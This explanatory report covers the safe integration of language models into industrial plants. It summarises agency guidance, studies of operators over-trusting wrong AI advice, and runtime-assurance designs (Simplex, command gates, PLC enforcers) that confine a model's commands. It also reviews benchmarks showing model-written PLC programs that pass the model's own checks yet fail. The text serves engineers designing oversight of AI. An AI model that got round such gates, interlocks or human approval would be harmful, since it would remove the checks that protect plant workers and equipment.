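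The most authoritative support for this position is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

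### The agencies' reasons

The main argument for limiting language models to advice is that they invent answers. A model can produce a false pressure limit that looks as plausible as a true one, and an operator who relies on it may run equipment in an unsafe condition.

Models can also become less accurate over time, which the agencies call drift. This happens when a plant changes and the training data no longer represent it. Freezing the model's weights doesn't prevent this. If technicians replace a pump, an assistant may keep quoting the old pump's limits until someone updates the documents the assistant uses.

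Engineers also struggle to find out why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its errors hard to correct and its decisions hard to audit. Tools for explaining a model's reasoning exist, but CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology. AI may respond too slowly for control tasks. It also makes the system more complex, giving attackers more connections to use and technicians new kinds of failure to trace.

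These weaknesses remain when a person makes the decision, but some of them matter less. A delay of 1.2 seconds is trivial if an operator then spends half a minute reading the answer. The operator may also know things that aren't in the model's input, for example that a bearing has started to grind or that a colleague changed a valve yesterday. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against their own senses and against separate temperature, vibration or voltage readings.

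There is also a statistical argument for advice. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents for safety, points out that people mostly fail through lapses of attention and expects an AI adviser's errors to be largely unrelated to those lapses. Suppose an operator misses one fault in ten and a model misses one in five. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault only once in fifty, so the advice makes the plant safer even though the model is worse than the operator. But if the operator stops looking and relies on the model, they miss one fault in five, twice as many as the operator would miss alone. The case for advice only therefore depends on people continuing to judge for themselves.

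### What the guidance permits

The agencies accept AI in plants, and their examples follow the levels of the Purdue model. Some PLCs and edge controllers at level 1 run small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies. At levels 2 and 3, plants use predictive models to look for early signs of faults, and AI may give operators recommendations. Language models are typically used in the office networks at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

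These are examples of typical use, so a language model on an industrial PC beside a machine doesn't violate them, but it is much closer to the process than the agencies expect. The agencies ask owners to first consider whether an established technology would do the same job.

They also prefer designs in which a program inside the plant network sends selected readings out to the AI system, which gets no permanent connection back in. In the opposite design, an assistant logs in to an OPC UA server and browses for whatever it needs. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) shows why live data are attractive. Its language model received temperatures, pressures and flow rates from a reactor test rig through an OPC UA server. It flagged impossible readings such as negative flow, and advised operators to make changes in steps of 5% with 30-second holds. A gateway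 could push the same readings out to the model without giving it a route to the controls.

The agencies do not rule out AI that acts on equipment, but they want owners to limit active control without a person in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, separate sensors or particular machine states that bring a person back into the decision. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the plant's existing change management. Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the process switches.

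The guidance is voluntary. Its sentence about safety decisions is narrower than the advice-only position, because the agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety. The sentence clearly covers a decision to stop a press when someone reaches into it, but it may not cover the choice of an oven setpoint well below the cut-off temperature. Anyone who wants a person to approve that setpoint too has to rely on the agencies' broader advice about human oversight.

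### Whether people notice a plausible mistake

The weak point of this arrangement is the person, who may rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This tendency is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The experiment closest to reviewing a PLC program used Python. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. Some of the agent's programs were correct, some visibly failed automatic checks, and others had a silent defect, meaning that they passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34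 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A controls engineer faces much the same problem with a PLC program that compiles and runs a normal cycle correctly but leaves the gas on when a temperature sensor breaks.

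People do no better with advice in plain language. In the first of three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 359 people answered reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer on randomly chosen questions. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Participants with the assistant got 71% of the questions right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for those without it. The average with the assistant was about 51%, so it raised the overall score slightly despite being wrong half the time. That gain is little reassurance in a factory, because one wrong action can cost far more than several good suggestions save.

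People distinguish good advice from bad, but only weakly. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted 77% of a model's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones.

Many such experiments, however, use volunteers with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced operator at a familiar machine may therefore do much better than Shaw and Nave's participants.

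Expertise does not guarantee that a person will catch bad advice, though. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, they were wrong too in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for lay participants. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

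None of these experiments gave plant operators wrong advice from a language model, so the rate at which they would catch such errors in a factory is unknown. Assuming that operators catch half of the plausible errors is reasonable for a calculation, though somewhat generous compared with the Python study's results.

### Two errors in a hundred

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations and two of them are wrong. An operator who catches half of the errors lets one wrong action through. At 20 recommendations a day, that is one wrong action every five days.

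The share of recommendations that end in a wrong action is *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the model's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the operator catches. An operator who catches half the errors only halves the risk, whereas even a SIL 1 safety function may fail on no more than one demand in ten.

Now suppose the vendor improves the model. Operators see fewer mistakes and begin to check less carefully.

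| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the operator catches | Wrong actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 15 | 20% | 12 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0% | 2 |

A small improvement in the model can let more errors through if it makes the operator check less carefully. If the model makes 100 errors and the operator catches 50% of them, 50 get through. If an improved model makes 75 errors but the operator now catches only 20%, 60 get through. Once the model makes fewer than 50 errors, the plant has fewer wrong actions than before even if nobody checks anything.

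But the plant then relies on the model. In the last row, the operator contributes nothing, so the model's error rate determines how often the machine does the wrong thing. The owner would need good evidence for that rate, which the advice-only position was supposed to make unnecessary.

Vigilance is likely to fall. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in microscope images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those cells. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. At 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven people had a higher miss rate than one person, because each person was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

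Cell images are very different from machine settings, but most of the experiments on AI advice had errors in a third to a half of the tasks. When only two in a hundred tasks have errors, operators have far less reason to be suspicious. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that suspicion fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

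Less checking can also be a sensible response to experience. Suppose an operator wrongly refuses 5% of good recommendations and catches half of the bad ones. If 20 in 1,000 recommendations are bad, about one refusal in six is justified. If only two are bad, about one refusal in fifty is justified. The other 49 delay production unnecessarily, and the operator's supervisor will probably notice them.

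### Time pressure, alarms and lost practice

Checking recommendations takes time. In the Python study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Some of the difference is the time spent on the repair itself. Still, five extra minutes for each of 100 recommendations a week would add up to more than a full eight-hour shift.

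It is less clear that time pressure makes people more likely to accept bad advice. Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants in their second experiment only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy on questions with an assistant available fell from 52% to 39%, but those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

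Alarms also compete for the operator's attention. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had AI support that detected a fault early, named its likely consequences and listed recovery steps. In two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In the third scenario, where a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms while the reactor was close to overheating, the AI support did not significantly improve the outcome.

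Filtering out non-critical alarms, a simpler measure, did help during the flood. Participants with the filter let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm significantly less often than those who saw every alarm. An assistant is thus least useful during an alarm flood, when the operator most needs help, and it can make the flood worse if it raises alarms of its own. The agencies warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error.

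The advice in this experiment was meant to be correct, so the results do not show how often operators would have caught a mistake. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that decision support improved performance and reduced workload in a simulated control room, but that over time operators may understand less of what is happening in the process as they come to depend on the guidance.

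Operators who depend on an assistant may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC list this among the risks, though they give no measurements. One programmer whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described getting "rusty" from generating everything with AI. The risk matters for the advice-only position because its fallback is manual operation. A plant that counts on operators to take over has to let them practise, for example by running regular shifts with the assistant switched off.

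### Making approval a real check

Supporters of human approval can reply that most of these experiments tested people with poor tools. An operator who sees only "Lower oven 2 to 180 degrees?" and two buttons has little to check the suggestion against. A better confirmation screen shows the old setpoint, the new one, the oven's present temperature and the page of the recipe or manual that supports the change.

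Ordinary software should read the old value and the temperature from the PLC, and copy the passage directly from the document. If the model writes them, it can generate a false temperature and recipe that both agree with its mistake. The software should also read the oven temperature again when the operator presses the button, since it may have changed.

A model's explanation of its own advice is a poor substitute for such evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The kind of explanation seems to matter, though. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, and were given different prompts to make them think. They overlooked errors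 least often when the prompt showed the plan's assumptions, and most often when the prompt consisted of "what if" questions. For the oven, the prompt might show the assumption that a particular type of part is inside, which the operator can check by looking.

Refusing advice should be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If operators can accept advice with one touch but must write a reason to refuse it, they will accept more of it, including bad advice.

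A warning from another source can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, again with deliberate errors in the advice for three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. A factory version would need three more models on the industrial PC, which would take 12 GB of extra memory if each had eight billion parameters at 4 bits. The models might also make the same errors, especially if they were all given the same outdated manual or data from the same faulty sensor.

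An independent measurement doesn't have that weakness. If the model recommends more heat because a sensor reads 150 degrees, a second thermometer can show that the oven is already at 200. For a PLC program, the equivalent is for the engineer to write tests from the machine's requirements before reading the model's code. Those tests can cover a broken sensor or a stuck valve even if the code doesn't.

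It also helps if people form a view before they see the advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same sign of overreliance. A maintenance assistant could ask the technician for the gauge reading and the likely cause before showing its own diagnosis. This takes extra time on every fault, so it suits expensive or irreversible actions better than routine ones.

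Finally, operators can practise on known errors. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. Mixed in were other images on which they got immediate feedback. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer of them in the rest but raised more false alarms. Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined feedback with payment for correct answers, and people rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, up from 20%, but still accepted the rest. A plant could insert deliberately wrong recommendations in the same way, provided that ordinary software keeps any that an operator accepts from reaching the PLC.

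### When an adviser becomes a decider

An operator who presses the button to approve a model's advice may not really be making the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a search for signs of trouble, which must be accessible, observable and available in time. An operator who can see only the model's summary of the sensor readings lacks access to those signs. An operator who has five seconds to approve a change that takes two minutes to check cannot find them in time. Both operators are legally and visibly in charge, but the model's advice in effect determines the outcome.

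Some designs remove the person's decision more openly. If a change goes ahead unless someone objects within 30 seconds, it can happen without anyone's approval while the operator is at another machine. If one button approves 40 changes at once, probably nobody reads them all. An assistant that hides alarms is also making decisions, even if it has no write access.

If operators accept 99.8% of recommendations in two seconds each, either the model is very good or they have stopped checking. The approval records alone can't show which, but testing the operators with deliberately wrong recommendations can. If they accept nine out of ten of those, the hazard analysis should assume that the model's errors reach the machine.

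## The case for letting a model act inside limits that other equipment enforces

People tend to stop checking a model that is usually right, but a short program that rejects oven setpoints above 200 degrees will keep checking every one, however good the model becomes. Some engineers would therefore let even an unreliable model act on a machine, provided that a simpler component they can verify decides which commands reach the machine.

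This kind of design, called runtime assurance, is decades older than language models. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, was designed with factories in mind.

### A complex controller with a simple one behind it

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant where researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The improvement needed only small changes to the PLC programs, but the line manager refused to install it. The technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. To address this problem, the paper presents Simplex, an architecture that lets a plant try new control software on a running process even if the software contains errors.

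The architecture has three parts. An advanced controller performs well but has not been verified. A baseline controller runs the machine less efficiently, but it can keep the machine safe and is simple enough to verify. A decision module reads the machine's current state and calculates which states the advanced controller's next command could lead to. If the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from all of those states, the module sends the command to the machine. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

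In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose programmers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange a list without altering its items, then check in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

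A machine command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex checks only whether the machine would remain recoverable. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are right. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has complex control software and a secondary controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The complex software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

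### Switching while recovery is still possible

One example is a gas oven with a separate cut-off that shuts off the gas at 250 degrees. Its engineers want ordinary control to keep the oven below 240. At full flame the oven warms by half a degree a second, and heat stored in the burner raises it by another 15 degrees after the gas is shut off. The baseline controller is a plain thermostat program that shuts off the gas, lets the oven cool and then holds it at 170.

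If the decision module checked only whether the next reading would be within the limit, it would let the flame burn until the oven was almost at 240 degrees. The thermostat program would then close the gas, but the oven would still peak near 255 and trip the cut-off. To keep the oven below 240, the module has to switch to the thermostat program by 225 degrees, or by 224 if it checks only every two seconds, because the oven can warm by a degree between checks.

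The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the machine safe. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues explain that identifying this region is a key step in setting the switching rule, and they find it with barrier certificates, a type of mathematical safety proof. The region depends on how the equipment behaves, so wear can shrink it. If the oven's gas valve starts to stick and closes ten seconds late, the oven gains another 5 degrees and peaks near 245, although no software has changed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures of this kind can invalidate a Simplex design, and they propose a version that allows for them.

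The decision module also has to run independently of the language model's timing. The model may take more than a second to generate a command and then generate nothing for an hour, while the oven can leave the recoverable region at any time. The PLC is the natural place for the module because it can check the temperature on every scan.

Some designs correct a command instead of switching controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, describes filters that change a command only as much as the safety rules require. If a model output a setpoint of 230 degrees, such a filter might write 200 instead. These filters work well for steering a vehicle, where small corrections keep the motion smooth. They work less well for a language model's setpoints, because 230 degrees is probably a mistake, and 200 may be just as wrong for the product. Rejecting the setpoint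 and alerting the operator is usually better.

### When nobody has verified the fallback

For many machines, it is difficult to build a baseline controller that engineers can prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need this proof because it checks plans while the machine runs. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The baseline controller, which may also be faulty, adds further commands that should bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout the simulation, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence it stored.

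For the oven, a sequence might be "full flame for two seconds, then close the gas and leave it closed". If the oven is at 220 degrees, the simulation predicts a peak of 236, and the module accepts the sequence. If the oven is at 226, the simulation predicts a peak of 242, so the module rejects the sequence and carries out the next stored command, which closes the gas.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. The module always holds a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one. The proof assumes that the machine starts with a safe sequence and that the module's predictions are correct, which requires an accurate model of the machine. The researchers also simulated 15 F-16 aircraft flown by imperfect neural networks. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control, but with the decision module in place, all 15 kept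 1,500 feet apart.

### Rules between a PLC and its machine

Checks can also come after the PLC. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) describes an enforcer placed between each PLC and the equipment it controls. The enforcer passes on permitted commands, suppresses forbidden ones, and inserts a required command if the PLC is about to finish its scan without issuing it. A rule can cover many scans, for example by keeping a pump off for a set time after its tank reads low. The paper proves that a PLC with an enforcer can produce only command sequences that obey the rules, and that the enforcer leaves sequences that already comply unchanged.

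Researchers tested the method on a simulated water-treatment plant with three PLCs, using five kinds of malware. In the first attack, one PLC ignored repeated requests from another to close a valve. A tank overflowed although all three enforcers were working, because no rule connected the request to the valve. After the researchers added a rule requiring the valve to close in the same scan as the request, the enforcer closed it itself.

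In another attack, malware opened and closed the valve in quick succession. The water level stayed normal and each command would have been acceptable alone, but rapid cycling eventually breaks valves. A rule that covered ten seconds of scans stopped the attack. A language model that kept reversing its own commands could cause the same damage, and checking each command separately would not detect the problem.

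The enforcers ran on separate chips at 1 MHz, at least a thousand times as fast as the PLCs' scans, so they added negligible delay. They work regardless of why a command is wrong, so they would also suit a PLC containing a language model. But they need correct sensor readings, and the researchers excluded attacks on the sensors.

### One request through six layers

A model running on a computer beside the PLC can have several such checks between it and the machine. Suppose an operator asks the model to lower oven 2 from 195 to 180 degrees for the next batch of painted parts.

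The first layer restricts the model's output to a fixed grammar, as in llmOS, so the model can produce only a write command with a listed oven and a number. The model cannot invent a variable or rewrite the PLC's program, but it can still swap two digits and output 810 degrees instead of 180. A type and range check then rejects anything that isn't a number from 120 to 200.

The command gate, a conventional program, then checks each proposed action against rules and the current machine state. It reads fresh values from the PLC and might refuse any change to an oven that is in the middle of a batch. If the model names oven 3 by mistake while oven 3 is busy, this rule blocks the command. A rate limit then rejects changes of more than 30 degrees and allows only one change every ten minutes.

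The last two layers don't depend on the model's computer. An interlock in the PLC shuts off the gas whenever the door is open, even if the door opens a moment after the gate approves the command. The separate safety circuit shuts off the gas above 250 degrees, whatever the PLC does.

| Layer | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grammar | Invented variables, other kinds of command | 810 degrees |
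| Type and range check | 810 degrees | A valid setpoint for the wrong oven |
| Command gate | A change to an oven in mid-batch | 130 degrees for oven 2 |
| Rate limit | A jump from 195 to 130 degrees | The same fall in three steps over 20 minutes |
| PLC interlock | Heating with the door open | Any permitted setpoint with the door closed |
| Safety circuit | Overheating, even if the PLC fails | Every temperature below 250 degrees |

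If the model sends a command for 165 degrees, the command passes all six layers. The oven is safe at 165, but paint that needs 180 does not harden. If that paint is meant to protect brake pipes from rust, someone could be hurt years later. The gate could catch this error if it had a record of which paint was on the parts. Engineers can also limit the model, for instance by letting it choose only from approved recipes and not set temperatures, but it could still choose the wrong recipe.

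The layers in the table may give less protection than they appear to. Plants may well run the first four on the same industrial PC as the model, where a single crash or intrusion could disable them all. Sha requires that the simple component always run on time and that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt it. Putting the gate on its own small computer, or in the PLC, is an easy way to meet both requirements.

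### Testing what a model proposes

Before engineers connect a model to a gate, they need to know what kinds of action it tends to propose. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) provides a framework for this and argues that testing whether a model finds the right fault is not enough. A model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and then recommend an action that relies on a faulty flow sensor or comes too late.

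The framework therefore evaluates an action record. It contains the proposed action and its parameters, the diagnosis, the evidence and its sources, the checks already made, the model's authority, its confidence, how to reverse the action, and information for later audits. The model's authority has three levels:

- At A0 it may explain, recommend checks and suggest that someone else take over, but it may not issue executable instructions.
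- At A1 it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve.
- At A2 it may propose actions within a predefined grammar and operating range.

Plant policy or bad sensor data can reduce the model's permissions during an incident, but the model cannot increase them by generating output that justifies expanding them.

A record then has to pass five gates. The first checks that it is complete and valid. The second checks that the evidence is current and fits the plant's state, and the third that the model's assessment of the hazard is good enough to justify its action. The fourth checks that the model's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action. The fifth checks that the predicted physical consequences are acceptable over a period fixed in advance, so that a model can't pass by proposing an action that causes harm only later. Holding, checking a sensor and calling for help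 all count as valid actions.

ADMITBench scores only records that pass all five of its gates, so a good result at one gate can't make up for failure at another. The score is weighted, with physical consequences counting for 30%. With weights alone, a record that was perfect except for disastrous physical consequences would still score 0.70. ADMITBench gives such a record no score and leaves it out of the ranking.

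The evidence for ADMITBench is thin so far. The framework has two plant profiles, a cooled reactor and a distillation column, both written by the team that built it. It has no held-out cases, and tests of actual models are still planned. Misra and colleagues also warn that a profile with incomplete procedures or wrong safety limits can produce misleading verdicts. ADMITBench runs offline and does not block commands on a live machine. Its main contribution at present is a precise list of what a gate should check.

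### Limits on programs before they run

When a model writes a PLC program, engineers can run slower checks before the program reaches the controller. A compiler finds errors in syntax and data types. A model checker searches a mathematical version of the program for any state that violates a specified property, such as "the gas is never on while the door is open". A simulation or test run shows what the program does with particular inputs.

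*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several such checks in a tool from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. The tool gives the model the existing project's variables and interfaces. The model writes its program and reviews it against a checklist. The tool then compiles the program and runs a test copy with forced inputs. It accepts the program only if its logs record that the current version passed every required check. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, and each check allows at most two repairs. If the program still fails, the tool reports the task as incomplete.

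In one test case, running the model's draft program exposed an error that compiling it did not. The controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed, but the draft used 2,500 in both cases. The tool detected the error when it forced the flow to low, and the model then corrected the program.

Tu and colleagues tested the tool with seven language models. On 117 small, self-contained tasks, an average of 72.6% of its programs passed a hidden test, compared with 63.9% for the best competing tool. A program passed if a model checker found that at least 80% of the properties held. On 65 tasks within larger projects, the programs scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for how closely their outputs matched those of a reference program, compared with 31.4 for the best competitor. This score excludes outputs that signal alarms and faults.

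When the checks were added one at a time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the checklist, 43.7 with compilation and 54.1 with test runs. With every check on, 24.4% of the output checks still found a wrong value. In a separate analysis of finished programs, the model checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers, which are common in PLC code. KUKA reports an average of 45% less development time in its internal projects, but this figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

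*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it also simulates the machine. A program may close a gripper, wait for a fixed time and then raise the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the part, even though the program gave every command in the right order. *PLCWorld* contains 100 tasks of this kind, with 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. It records separately whether each program finished the job and whether it broke a safety rule.

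GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, wrote programs without extra tools. They succeeded in 84% of the easy cases and 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control cases that ran. All these programs went through a basic check of their form and their inputs and outputs, but 37% of the cases that passed still ended in failure, a safety violation or both.

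Kim and colleagues also adapted four tools that check and repair code, all using GPT-5.5. None consistently improved on GPT-5.5 alone. The table shows what happened to programs that passed each tool's own checks.

| Tool and check passed | Tasks | Cases | Finished the job | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPLC, compiler | 94 | 452 | 64% | 14% |
| SemaPLC, compilation and test runs | 89 | 414 | 58% | 20% |
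| Agents4PLC, model checker | 11 | 40 | 93% | 0% |

The rows cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Model checking has the best result, but Agents4PLC ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks, and the 11 it verified were probably among the easier ones. All three failures in the model-checking row came from a single program. The program had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor would then confirm that the part had arrived. GPT-5.5 had misinterpreted the sensor's signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for the signal before releasing the part and never released it. The properties for the model checker contained the same mistake, and the program satisfied them.

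A check is therefore much weaker when the same model writes the program and the test. Engineers can write the properties to be checked themselves and include the machine in the analysis. Lee and Bae (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments*, report that most formal methods for PLCs examine one program in isolation. Their method also analyzes the physical process and the delays between controllers, for example in a system of two tanks whose pumps are controlled by different PLCs.

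Nobody has compared the simulated machines in *PLCWorld* with measurements from real ones, and neither *PLCWorld* nor *SemaPLC* tested a small language model. Both studies still give good reason not to load a program just because it has passed a tool's own checks.

Permissions can prevent that from happening by accident. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that knows a plant's inputs, outputs and existing programs and has four levels of access. At the first level it only answers questions, and at the second it writes code when the engineer asks. At the third the engineer starts the compiler, and at the fourth the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC. In a demonstration on a small plant that sorts metal discs by colour, the assistant correctly answered that there were no blue discs, then wrote a sorting program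 that the engineer compiled and loaded.

The levels ensure that generated code doesn't reach the PLC without a deliberate human decision. They do little to ensure that the code is correct, because they don't require a simulation or test between compiling and loading. Given the *PLCWorld* results, simulation or testing needs its own level. Kersting and Benndorf have tried the assistant on one plant and haven't yet evaluated it quantitatively.

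### Rules that nobody wrote

Each of these designs can only be as safe as its rules. The water tank overflowed even though three enforcers were working, because one rule was missing. Existing interlocks may have more gaps than their owners think, because engineers wrote them for trained operators, who rarely change a setpoint twenty times in an hour or ask for something absurd.

Supporters can reply that the rules only have to exclude harm, not describe good control, and that the plant's hazard analysis should already list the ways harm can occur. A gate can also block every command that engineers have not expressly allowed. If a model may choose only among 40 approved recipes for three ovens, there are 120 possible commands, and an engineer can review them all.

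This works well for single commands but less well for sequences. Two consecutive commands already allow 14,400 combinations, and the attack on the valve caused damage through the order of its commands. Limiting how often the model may act makes most of these sequences impossible, and has almost no downside for a slow process such as an oven.

### When blocking or stopping is itself dangerous

When a gate blocks a command, the old setting stays in place, and that setting may be dangerous. If a paint oven is overheating and the model correctly commands a 60-degree drop, the 30-degree rate limit blocks it. The engineers could exempt reductions from the limit for the paint oven, which is safer when cooler, but they would have to work out the safe direction for each machine, because fast cooling can crack the lining of a glass furnace.

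Stopping the whole machine raises the same problem, because some equipment does not become safe just by stopping. The Simplex design of 1995 already included a separate safety controller for such equipment. Mehmood and colleagues give the extreme example of an aircraft swarm, where the safe sequence might keep every plane flying in its own circle until a person can intervene. This kind of fallback can be the most expensive part of the design, and a vendor who offers only a gate that blocks commands has not supplied the fallback.

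### The cost of false alarms

A decision module that rejects every new command satisfies the safety proof for Black-Box Simplex, but it makes the advanced controller useless. Real gates block fewer commands, but they still block some wrongly. Suppose a model issues 200 commands a day and the gate wrongly blocks 3% of them. If each of those six errors stops the line for five minutes, a line that runs day and night loses half an hour a day, or 2% of its production. A supervisor can recover that time by switching off the gate, and the accident the gate would have prevented may be years away. Machine builders know this problem from guards and door switches, and ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, requires designers to make the interlocks hard to defeat.

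Better design can make refusals less disruptive. The line can keep running after a refusal if the PLC keeps its previous setting, and in Black-Box Simplex the advanced controller regains control as soon as it proposes a safe command. If the system logs which rule caused each refusal, engineers can correct a rule that is too strict without changing the others.

Plants can also remove much of the incentive to switch off the gate by letting only the gate's account write to the PLC. With the gate off, the model can then only give advice. An administrator could still give the model's own account write access, so the plant should control that change as strictly as the removal of a machine guard.

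## The case for assuring the model itself

A command gate catches only what its rules describe, so a paint oven can still end up at 165 degrees when the paint needs 180. Once engineers have written all the rules they can, such errors become rarer only if the model chooses correctly more often. A plant needs evidence about the model before it can rely on that.

Gathering that evidence looks hopeless for a general chatbot. A 30-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take 10¹⁵⁰ forms, and the vendor may replace the model next month. The evidence is much easier to gather for a model with one narrow job. Suppose a computer beside a paint shop's PLC turns operators' typed requests into one of 12 actions, such as lowering oven 2 by ten degrees, slowing the conveyor or calling maintenance. The software restricts the model's output to a single token, a letter from A to L, and an ordinary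 program carries out the matching action. Nobody changes the weights after testing. Engineers can review all 12 actions, collect thousands of real requests, ask experienced operators to mark the right action for each, and count the model's mistakes.

The argument works less well for a model that writes PLC programs, because nobody can list all the programs in advance.

### Who makes the argument

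TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue and calls its central idea "functional trustworthiness". A developer has to define statistically where the system will work, set minimum performance levels according to the risk, and show with independent samples that the system reaches them.

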